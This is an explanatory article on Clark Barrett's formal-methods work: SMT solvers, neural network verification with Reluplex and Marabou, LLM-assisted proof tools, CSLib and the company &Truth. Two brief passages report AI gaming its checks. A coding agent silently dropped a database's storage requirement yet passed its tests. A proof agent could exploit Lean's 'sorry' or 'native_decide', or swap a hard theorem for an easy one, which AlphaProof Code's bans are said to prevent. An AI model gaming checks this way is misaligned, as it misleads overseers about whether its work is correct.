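# Clark Barrett on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee for AI safety

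## Clark Barrett's work and what a formal guarantee means

Clark Barrett is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on automated reasoning, the field that builds programs to search for or check logical proofs. Engineers have long used such programs to find faults in computer chips and ordinary software. Barrett helped apply these methods to neural networks and, more recently, to code written by language models. That work brought him into AI safety, where a mathematical proof looks like the strongest possible assurance. It also bears on what exactly people have proved when they say they have proved an AI system safe.

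In some of his earliest work, Barrett helped build tools for assertion-based verification of hardware at 0-In Design Automation, now part of Siemens. An engineer writes statements that must always hold of a circuit, such as that two units never write to the same memory cell at once, and the tools look for a sequence of signals that breaks one of them. Stanford University's *Clark Barrett*, a faculty profile, describes these tools as among the first of their kind to succeed in industry.

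The same profile credits his 2003 Stanford dissertation with introducing the technique now called satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. "Introducing" is a little generous, since several groups developed similar methods in the same few years. A newer version of Stanford University's *Clark Barrett* more modestly describes him as "an early pioneer". He has worked on solvers throughout his career. CVC (Cooperating Validity Checker) appeared in 2002, and its successors include CVC3, CVC4 and today's cvc5.

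Barrett taught at New York University's Courant Institute until 2016, when he moved to Stanford. There he directs the Center for Automated Reasoning and co-directs the Center for AI Safety. He won the Computer Aided Verification conference's award in 2021 and 2024. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source computer science library for Lean, lists his affiliations as Stanford and Amazon. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program checks every proof. Barrett leads the cvc5 project and is co-chief executive of &Truth, a company founded in early 2026 to verify software with AI, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

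How much of this counts as AI safety depends on who defines the term. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists formal methods first among its research areas, but its description limits them to "conventional software and hardware systems", which excludes neural networks. On his home page, Barrett lists AI safety and AI-assisted verification among his interests, along with SMT and hardware design.

### Model, specification and proof

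Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property for every input the property covers. Every result consists of a model of the system, a specification, and a proof that the model satisfies the specification.

The model is a mathematical description of the system. Nobody can prove theorems directly about a running computer, because it is a physical object. People instead reason about a description of what each instruction does, how memory behaves, and what the operating system returns when a program calls it. Any such description leaves things out. A typical model of a program omits heat and power cuts, and often how long a calculation takes.

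The specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of lean-zip, a project that implements a common data compression format in Lean. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original file. The specification is that decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for every string of data *x* and every compression setting, which covers infinitely many files.

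The equation does not guarantee everything a compressor should do. For example, a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies the equation but saves no space. Anyone who wants to guarantee small files has to state that as a further property and prove it separately.

The proof is a chain of reasoning, and a machine can check every step. In the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, separates finding a proof from checking it. Software searches for a proof by trying steps and backing out of dead ends, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished argument. Only the kernel has to be correct. The search software can be enormous, full of faults or a language model, because a bad proof will fail the check. But the kernel cannot detect a specification that doesn't capture what was intended, and Pant advises validating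 what the specification means before generating any code or proof.

### A five-line program

A small example shows how the parts fit together. This program takes a whole number and returns its size without the sign:

```
function size(x):
    if x < 0:
        return -x
    else:
        return x
```

Suppose the specification is that the result is never negative. A programmer might test it by running size(−3), which returns 3. That test checks only −3, and each further test checks only one more number. Testing every input is sometimes possible, but the number of inputs grows quickly. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them each second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

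With an SMT solver, the engineer turns the question round and asks for an input that breaks the specification. Write *r* for the result. The program then becomes a formula:

(*x* < 0 and *r* = −*x*) or (*x* ≥ 0 and *r* = *x*)

The engineer adds the opposite of the specification, *r* < 0, to this, and the solver checks whether both can be true. If *x* < 0, then *r* = −*x*, which is positive. If *x* ≥ 0, then *r* = *x*, which is at least zero. Both cases contradict *r* < 0, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists and the property holds for every whole number.

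The same method works in general. Let *P* be the formula for the program and *S* the specification. The statement "for every input, *P* implies *S*" is true exactly when nothing satisfies both *P* and not-*S*. If a search covers every possibility and finds nothing that satisfies both, it proves the statement.

A solver can cover every possibility without trying the inputs one at a time. Its "satisfiability" part chooses which of the basic statements (such as *x* < 0) to treat as true and which as false, and its "theories" part checks whether those choices are consistent as arithmetic. When they are not, the solver records the reason for the contradiction and skips every later combination that contains it, so one contradiction can rule out an enormous number of inputs. This is how solvers handle formulas far larger than this one. A solver may still run out of time or return "unknown", which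 is neither a proof nor a counterexample. For some kinds of arithmetic, including the multiplication of unknown whole numbers, no algorithm can settle every case.

The proof above relies on a model that treats *x* as a whole number of any size. Many programming languages store such numbers in 32 bits, which limits them to the range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest number in that range has no positive partner, so in a language such as Java, negating it wraps round and produces the same negative number. If the engineer replaces the ideal numbers with 32-bit ones and runs the solver again, it returns "satisfiable" along with a counterexample, *x* = −2,147,483,648, even though the program and the specification have not changed. Both answers are correct for their models, but only the 32-bit model matches the machine.

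An engineer who finds this can repair the program, or can keep it and add the assumption that *x* is greater than −2,147,483,648. With that assumption the proof succeeds, but someone has to make sure that no other part of the software passes in that number.

### Where the guarantee stops

By definition, a formal guarantee covers only the behaviour its specification describes, and it holds only if the world matches the model.

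The more familiar problem is a gap in the specification. "Never negative" is a poor specification for the program above, since a program that always returns 7 also satisfies it. Adding that the result must equal either *x* or −*x* closes that gap. Such gaps are easy to see in five lines of code but harder to see in real software. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed its tests. Unless someone had written into the specification that the database must keep what it stores, a valid proof could still have shown that this useless database met its specification.

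A large recent project illustrates gaps in the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the verification company Theorem proved specified security properties at 239 entry points (places where other code can call in) across 123 open-source libraries. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, lists some of the conditions. The proofs depend on a model of how the Linux operating system behaves. They cover programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time, carry all their library code inside a single file, and use the instruction set of RISC-V, an open processor design. The proofs don't cover running the same libraries in parallel threads on an Intel chip. The libraries may well be just as secure there, but showing that would take a further argument.

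The size of a proof does not widen its scope. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines for the proof assistant Rocq in a single verification project. Keles is optimistic about the technology, but he is not especially reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system. He argues that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems described this way still turn out to have bugs.

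Ordinary testing has the same two weaknesses, usually in a worse form. A test suite also depends on assumptions about what the program is for and what conditions it will meet, but these often go unwritten, while people writing a proof have to state them. A critic of the Anthropic and Theorem result can therefore check each condition against a given data centre. Within those conditions the proof covers every input, which no practical amount of testing could do.

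A person who has "proved an AI system safe" has proved that a model of the system, or more often of part of it, satisfies a property that somebody chose to write down. The word "safe" is too imprecise to check, so someone has to replace it with a statement that a machine can check, and then argue that this statement captures what people meant by "safe".

### The public record of Barrett's views

Barrett's public positions come from talks, where he speaks for himself, and from papers with many authors. His name on a joint paper is good evidence that he accepts its main position, but weak evidence that he agrees with any particular sentence.

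The earliest relevant paper Barrett co-wrote is the 2017 paper on Reluplex, a method he developed with four colleagues for proving properties of neural networks. In 2019 he spoke for himself as a guest on a podcast about SMT, formal methods, Gödel and God. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of approaches to AI safety built on quantitative guarantees. Barrett is the thirteenth of its seventeen authors, so its arguments can't be attributed to him alone. He later took part in meetings about the idea, and was listed as one of nine presenters at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025.

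On 13 November 2025, Barrett gave an hour-long online seminar, "When AI met AR" (AR stands for automated reasoning). The invitation (Lummis, 2025, *GSAI Seminar November 2025*) includes a two-sentence abstract and recommends two research papers. The recording went online the same day. *When AI met AR* (2026), a later listing on the discussion forum LessWrong, places the talk in a monthly series on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The talk is Barrett's own statement, but the recommended papers report research results and don't show his opinions on safety.

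Most of the 2026 material concerns code. The February CSLib paper has eight authors, with Barrett listed first. On 4 May he spoke about CSLib to students in Pasadena, according to the organisers' notice, Caltech's *CAIA Stanford Speaker Event* (2026). Barrett wrote *CSLib*, the abstract of another talk that year, in the first person, so it is one of the few short texts that are plainly his. His remarks at an October session of Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator, are also in his own words.

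&Truth launched publicly on 29 October 2026. Ullrich (2026), one of the architects of Lean, announced the same day that he had joined as "Chief Lean Officer". The launch is the weakest evidence of what Barrett himself thinks, because the claims about the company's speed and purpose are corporate statements, and Kim and TrustList quote only his co-founders, Ilya Sergey and Chris Hsu.

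## Proofs about a neural network and the gap to a safe system

A trained neural network is in some ways easier to prove things about than ordinary software. Once training ends, its weights are fixed numbers, and the network is a long formula that multiplies, adds and applies one simple function over and over. It doesn't call an operating system or wait for another thread. But testing works badly on it, because the inputs vary continuously, so no test suite can try them all, and a change too small for a person to notice can flip the answer. Neural network verification applies formal verification to a trained network, offering a proof about every input in a region instead of a sample of them.

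### The collision-avoidance networks

Barrett's first work on this concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers kept the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried people who had to fit it on certified aircraft hardware. The developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

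Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that this was not enough, because the system could still give a bad answer for inputs between the tested ones.

Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we know which of these two cases applies to each unit, the network can be described by linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm called simplex solves quickly. But 300 units with two cases each give 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number.

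Reluplex delays splitting each ReLU unit into its two cases. It gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to break the ReLU rule. Simplex finds values that fit the linear equations. The program then looks for a unit that breaks the ReLU rule, repairs it, fixes any problems the repair caused, and repeats the process. It splits a unit only after five repairs. Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and a unit whose input must be positive needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, they didn't need to split the rest.

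They illustrate this with a tiny network whose output always equals its input. The program must work out whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. One hidden unit then outputs 0.5 from an input of 0, which breaks the rule, so the program raises the unit's input, and then raises the network's input to 0.5 to match. After one more adjustment, all the values fit, and the program has its answer without splitting any cases.

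Each solver had four hours for each of eight simple queries about the real networks. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. The general solvers, Z3 and Barrett's own CVC4, solved none.

The harder properties took much longer. The table lists most of them, with the total running time across all networks that produced an answer.

| Property | Result | Time |
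|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
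| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | – |
| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the network says "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

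The two false properties were false for different reasons. In one case, the group decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably, since they tend to repeat their previous advice, and that the specification was wrong. In the other, the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the group planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. They proved this by showing how to convert any formula in 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a ReLU network that can reach a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that verified every network in polynomial time would therefore settle the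 open question of whether P equals NP. The result doesn't rule out a solver that works well on the networks engineers build.

### Local robustness

Much of the later work concerns local robustness, a property that is easier to state. A network is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of that one.

A toy network computes the score 2·ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂) and answers "yes" when the score is positive. At the input (1.0, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If each input can change by at most 0.2, *x*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both stay positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The score is lowest when *x*₁ is smallest and *x*₂ is largest, which gives 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9. Since this is still positive, it proves that the network answers "yes" for all the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

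If the inputs can move by 0.6, *x*₂ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 and its ReLU could be in either case. When *x*₂ is negative, the score is 2·*x*₁, which is at least 0.8. When *x*₂ is positive, the score can drop to 2 × 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.3, so the input (0.4, 1.1) is a counterexample. In general, the lowest score for a change of *d* (up to 1) is 1.5 − 3*d*, so the answer is stable for any change smaller than 0.5.

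Katz and colleagues ran this kind of check on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points and five distances. Three points were robust at every distance. At the other two, Reluplex found counterexamples for the larger distances and proofs for the smaller ones. Larger regions generally took longer to check. One point took six seconds at a distance of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. The group also tried to prove robustness at all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network and so doubles the number of ReLUs. This worked only on small networks.

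### From Marabou to the 2026 competition

Barrett, Katz and others later rewrote Reluplex from scratch as a tool called Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, with Barrett as last author) describes the second version, in which a different procedure has replaced the original as the default. That procedure adds up how badly the current values break the ReLU rules and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou also computes bounds layer by layer and handles more than ten kinds of nonlinear function. It came second overall in the field's 2023 competition. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the older method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

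Marabou has also been useful outside aviation. Researchers applied it to Decima, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, to check whether users could get a job run sooner by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this was impossible for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but found that it was possible for some.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition, which Marabou did not enter. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses a graphics processor to propagate bounds through the network and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. The verifier vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude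 Code, finished close behind. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, some of which had originally taken days to check.

A solve rate of 94% is impressive, but people chose these problems with the tools in mind. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its 18 problems allow a change to only a single pixel. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of two image classifiers that use the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The team deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of their images correctly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the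 larger of the two transformers.

Making a network more robust also lowers its accuracy. For one 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network classified 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable for 66% when each colour value could shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design trained for shifts of up to 8 steps classified 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%.

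Language poses obstacles to verification besides network size. One benchmark concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are machines when a user asks. The verified network is a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and its input is a list of numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence. The researchers draw a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a question, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives everything in the box the same label. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

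### Why the proofs don't add up to a safe system

A local robustness proof covers only a small region around an input that somebody chose. Proofs for two hundred photographs cover two hundred small boxes in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a new photograph will almost certainly fall outside all of them. Robustness also does not mean that the answer is right, since a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. People want a proof that the network recognises every pedestrian, but nobody knows how to specify exactly which arrays of pixels contain one.

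The ACAS Xu properties avoid that problem because distances and speeds have a plain physical meaning. But the properties describe only the network's advice. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

The proofs also assume that the running program matches the network in the theorem. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that verifiers check a translated copy, often using ideal real numbers where the deployed program rounds. The paper's co-authors include Katz, who led the Reluplex paper, and Haoze Wu, who led the Marabou 2.0 paper. Rounding can change the result near a decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues had to choose a single software version for judging counterexamples, and they concede that no verdict on a borderline case is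 independent of the implementation.

Verifiers can have bugs and rounding errors. Katz and colleagues said that Reluplex could not guarantee a sound result because it used rounded arithmetic. In 2026 the competition's organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. Marabou can produce a certificate that a separate checker examines, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs, but not with all of Marabou's features switched on. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require such certificates from everyone. I expect the field to fix this problem well before it can verify a large language model.

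Even a flawless proof about a network is only a component guarantee, meaning that it covers one part of a system and holds under stated assumptions about the rest. System-level safety means the absence of unacceptable harm from the whole system, including its sensors, users and surroundings. Suppose engineers prove that a car's braking controller always stops the car in time when the detector reports a pedestrian, but the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. In a fleet that encounters 1,000 pedestrians a day, the detector will miss one about every ten days, and the car will not brake. The proof is still valid when this happens, because it covers only pedestrians the detector reports.

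Daggitt, a co-author of the Marabou 2.0 paper, writes in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (2025) that the field has made impressive progress on verifying small and medium-sized networks. But he says the methods have proved harder to deploy than people anticipated, partly because they have to work together with other reasoning tools.

Barrett has written little in his own voice about these limits. The closest he comes is a short statement he wrote for the Future of Life Institute as a director of Stanford University's Center for AI Safety. He writes that as AI systems grow more complicated, it becomes important to develop techniques for "understanding, decomposing, and explaining their complexity and behavior". Decomposing a system makes it possible to prove guarantees about its components, but he does not discuss in the statement what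 those proofs would establish about the whole system.

### A proof about the whole control loop

Barrett and his co-authors have tried to go beyond verifying a single component. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024, with Barrett as last author) studies a small spacecraft that must dock with another. It has to reach a square 0.7 metres wide around its target without breaking a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. A network chooses the thrust at each time step. Each choice changes the craft's position and speed, which are the network's next inputs, so a proof about one decision is not enough. Copying the network for every step would make the verification problem far too large, since docking typically takes 50 steps or more.

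The group instead trained a second network, the certificate, which gives every state of the craft a number *V*. They needed three things to hold, for some limits α > β and some ε > 0:

- *V* is at most β in every starting state.
- *V* is at least α in every unsafe state.
- Whenever *V* is at most β and the craft has not arrived, the next step lowers *V* by at least ε.

*V* starts at or below β and only falls from there, so the craft can never enter an unsafe state. *V* also has a lowest possible value, so it cannot fall forever, and the craft must eventually arrive. Each condition involves at most one step, which lets Marabou check it for every state in the region. When Marabou found a counterexample, the group added nearby points to the training data, retrained both networks and checked again.

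The controller they verified has two hidden layers of 20 units each. With a single certificate, they could cover starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis within a 12-hour limit. A chain of five certificates, each guaranteeing that the craft reaches the region the next one covers, extended this to 11 metres, and the fastest run took about 5.7 hours. Training without certificates would not have been enough. In 4,000 simulated trials, one somewhat larger network trained that way docked every time but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them.

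This is a much stronger result than local robustness, because it covers what the craft does over time. It still depends on a model in which the craft moves in a plane, under a standard linear approximation of orbital motion that the group converted into discrete time steps. The model also assumes that the controller receives its exact position and velocity and that the thrusters carry out its commands. Dalrymple and colleagues would call these equations, which have four variables, a world model. In a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), the group also tried reachability analysis on the same task, computing all the states the system could reach, but obtained no formal guarantee from it.

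### What stress testing adds

Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the Reluplex paper and co-directs the Center for AI Safety with Barrett, uses simulation to look for failures. His early work led to ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. In Stanford HAI's interview *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), he describes running a system through huge numbers of simulations to collect failures, sort them into types and estimate how often they happen. A proof doesn't provide that estimate, and it can't easily account for a camera in the rain, which a simulator can at least approximate.

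Failures are rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, plain simulation needs about a million encounters to produce 100 misses, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Kochenderfer's group uses AI models and statistical sampling to steer the search towards failures, so that fewer simulations are needed. Testers who oversample difficult conditions, such as darkness, can correct for this by weighting each failure by how common those conditions are.

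Showing that a system is very safe takes more testing. The fleet above would miss a pedestrian only once in ten years if its detector's miss rate were about 1 in 3.65 million. Testers relying on random trials alone would need roughly 11 million encounters without a miss to show that with 95% confidence.

Those numbers are only as accurate as the simulator. Kochenderfer says there is "no hard guarantee that your model didn't miss something", and that simulation can only help build a case for safety. He recommends following it with a limited deployment, as the robotaxi company Waymo did in San Francisco, and using the results to correct the simulator before expanding. A proof about the braking controller would still save work, since testers could focus on the detector and on whether the proof's assumptions hold in real traffic.

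## From verifying neural networks to verifying code written by language models

Provers work best on the parts of an AI system that are ordinary software, such as the braking controller. Since 2023 Barrett has moved more of his work towards such software, especially code that language models write or help to verify.

The change was gradual. In August 2023 Barrett was listed first on *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, the report of a workshop that Google hosted. Its more than twenty authors are in alphabetical order, so this doesn't show that he led it. The report is about dual use, the problem that models that help programmers and defenders also help attackers invent new attacks and carry out old ones faster. Proving a network robust would do little against that danger, because it comes from what people do with a model's output. Two months later Barrett co-wrote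 the paper on Lemur, a system in which a language model helps to verify programs. But the second version of Marabou and the spacecraft docking proofs both came out in 2024, so for at least a year he was doing both kinds of work.

Barrett does not seem to have published an explanation of the shift, so the reasons have to be inferred from his work. One likely reason is that the leading language models are far too large for any network verifier. Another is that these models became good at the part of program verification that used to need an expert. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make verification much cheaper and also more necessary, because he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. Barrett's recent projects fit that argument well, though this doesn't show that he was following it.

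### One round of Lemur

Loops are a long-standing obstacle in program verification. This program adds 2 to *s* once for each step from 0 up to *n*, where *n* is any whole number from zero upwards:

```
i = 0
s = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + 2
```

The verifier must prove that *s* = 2*n* when the loop ends. It can check *n* = 1, *n* = 2 and so on, but it will never finish the list. To cover every *n* at once, it needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass through the loop and after every pass.

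Finding invariants takes some insight, and verifiers often leave it to the programmer. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, hands much of the work to SMT solvers, but users still often have to write the invariants themselves. In a 2025 post on Dafny's site, *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*, researchers explain that most developers have never learned the logic this requires. They had already proposed dafny-annotator, a tool in which a language model suggests the missing annotations.

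Lemur, which Barrett built with Haoze Wu and Nina Narodytska, works on the same principle. For the program above, one round could go like this:

1. Lemur gives the language model the program and the claim, and asks for a statement that is true whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. The model proposes "*s* = 2*i* and *i* ≤ *n*".
2. The verifier assumes the proposal and checks whether it would be enough to prove the claim. The loop ends only when *i* ≥ *n*. Together with *i* ≤ *n*, this gives *i* = *n*, and so *s* = 2*n*. The proposal is useful.
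3. The verifier then checks whether the proposal is true. At the start both variables are zero, so it holds. If it holds at the top of the loop and *i* is still below *n*, the next pass adds 1 to *i* and 2 to *s*, and it holds again. The verifier accepts it, which proves the claim for every *n*.

Suppose the model had proposed "*s* = 2*n*" instead. Because this restates the conclusion, it would pass the second step, but it would fail the third because *s* starts at 0, which makes the statement false at the outset when *n* = 1. Lemur would then prompt the model for a repaired version. If the verifier shows that a proposal is useful but can neither prove nor refute it, Lemur can treat the proposal as a new claim and prompt the model for something that would help prove it.

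The three researchers proved that the method is sound, meaning that if the verifier is correct, Lemur will not report a false claim as proved, however bad the model's suggestions are. A weak model only makes Lemur slower or less successful. On a standard set of 133 small C programs, Lemur with GPT-4 solved 107, while the verifier it relied on solved 68 by itself.

### From loops to data structures

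VeriStruct, which Barrett's group and collaborators published in October 2025, is designed to verify whole modules. It works with Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. A module such as a queue has several functions that read and change the same stored data, so a fault in one can break the others. The language model has to write a mathematical description of what the stored data represents, an invariant that every function must preserve, a specification for each function, and hints for the proof. Models often get Verus's syntax wrong, so VeriStruct's prompts include guidance on it, and a separate stage repairs annotations that Verus rejects.

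It completed ten of eleven modules and verified 128 of their 129 functions. That is a high success rate on a small test set. The model wrote both the specifications and the proofs, so the functions were verified against its own annotations, and someone still has to judge whether those annotations describe the right behavior.

Barrett's online seminar, *When AI met AR*, came a few weeks later, on 13 November 2025. Its abstract notes that AI and automated reasoning have both advanced a great deal, and proposes using them together to help address AI safety. Automated reasoning can prove things about an AI system, as Reluplex did for the collision-avoidance networks, and AI can help automated reasoning, as in Lemur. The abstract doesn't favour either approach or present verified code as a replacement for verified networks.

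### Why the model needn't be trustworthy

Kleppmann thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, even though they make fluent mistakes, because a proof checker rejects any false step and the model then has to try again.

Lean makes this separation sharper than Lemur does. People have to trust only Lean's small kernel, the statement of the theorem and the definitions that statement uses, rather than the program verifier Lemur relies on, which is a large piece of software with bugs of its own.

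However, the model must not be able to change the rules. Lean has a command, `sorry`, that lets a user skip a step and come back to it later, and another, `native_decide`, that relies on compiled code outside the kernel. Both are useful to people, but an agent trying to finish a proof could use them as loopholes. According to AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026), AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system of AI agents that writes Lean proofs about software, bans both commands and replays every proof in a fresh environment. The agents may draft specifications, but only people can approve them. Without this rule, an agent that failed to prove a difficult theorem could replace it with an easy one.

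### What CSLib adds

A proof in Lean can use only what someone has already defined in Lean. Mathematicians have Mathlib, a huge shared library of definitions and theorems, but Lean has had much less computer science. CSLib, the open-source library that Barrett and seven co-authors described in February 2026, is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib did for mathematics. It is intended to include the subject's basic theory and tools for reasoning about code in ordinary programming languages.

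Suppose we want to prove that a sorting program written by AI finishes within a certain number of steps. The theorem needs definitions of a step and of what each instruction in the programming language does. If a model writes new definitions for every project, people have to inspect them every time, because the kernel can't check whether a definition matches a real language. With a shared library, many people can examine one set of definitions and then reuse it. Models can also learn from the library, as they learned from Mathlib.

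Barrett presented CSLib in October 2026 at Y Combinator's Paper Club, where he also covered how to get from a specification in English to verified code. Lean can check the proof of a formal statement, but not whether that statement correctly translates the English.

### The company

&Truth, the company Barrett runs with Chris Hsu, launched publicly on 29 October 2026 with $70 million in seed funding. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it is building on Lean and CSLib. It says the money came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital but does not name them. TrustList noted at the launch that the company had announced no product, price or customer. Ullrich, who joined as Chief Lean Officer, keeps his role at the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean.

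The company claims that AI speeds up formal verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds a further factor of 100, for a combined factor of 10,000. At that rate, a proof that once took 20 person-years, or about 40,000 working hours, would take four hours. Kim reports that the announcement gave no benchmark results for either figure, so both remain company estimates. As a co-founder, Barrett has a financial interest in people believing them. That interest is also relevant to his current public statements about how far verification can go, but it is no reason to doubt the research he published earlier.

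In November the company released &Atlas, an interactive map of more than 100 million lines of open-source C code in over 3,000 codebases, showing which parts the company has verified. In *&Truth launches Atlas map of open-source C verification* (Lagonsin, 2026), Barrett says the company wants to "verify entire software ecosystems, not just isolated programs" and that the map shows both the company's progress and the "immense challenge".

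So far &Truth has verified a little over 100,000 lines, about 0.1% of the map, and has found defects that it is reporting privately to the maintainers. It says it has recently been verifying thousands of lines a day. Even at 10,000 lines a day, the rest would take about 27 years, and programmers would keep changing the code during that time. The company is presumably counting on getting much faster.

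The company's proofs begin with memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and the absence of undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose results the C language doesn't define. Proving that the code does its job is a later goal. The company says that anyone can check its proofs in Lean, but outsiders can't do so until it open-sources them, which it plans to do.

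### Results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Better evidence for Barrett's bet comes from two groups outside his company. The first group, Anthropic and Theorem, ran a project on 123 open-source libraries in which Claude wrote the proofs. Anthropic published the results in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a week before &Truth launched.

The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a stream of semi-random inputs into one entry point and watches for a crash. The researchers turned each test into a theorem about all inputs up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the limit is 64 megabytes, and the theorem is that the code exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of possible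 inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only have tried a tiny fraction of them.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives an average of around 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or over 30 lines per instruction. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

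This strongly supports the idea that language models can verify existing software on a large scale. But the property is modest, since a library that never crashed but always returned wrong answers would satisfy it. The proofs also assume the modelled Linux system and the single-threaded RISC-V programs described earlier. In one case the project went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

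Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code on 10 November 2026, with the encrypted messenger Signal as its first public target. In four weeks its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on roughly 26,000 lines of specification that people have to trust, plus a model of the processor. The proofs cover the handshake that sets up a conversation and the mechanism that keeps changing its keys. They establish four properties, including that earlier messages stay secret if an attacker steals today's keys. AI Founders also reports that, as a control, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure.

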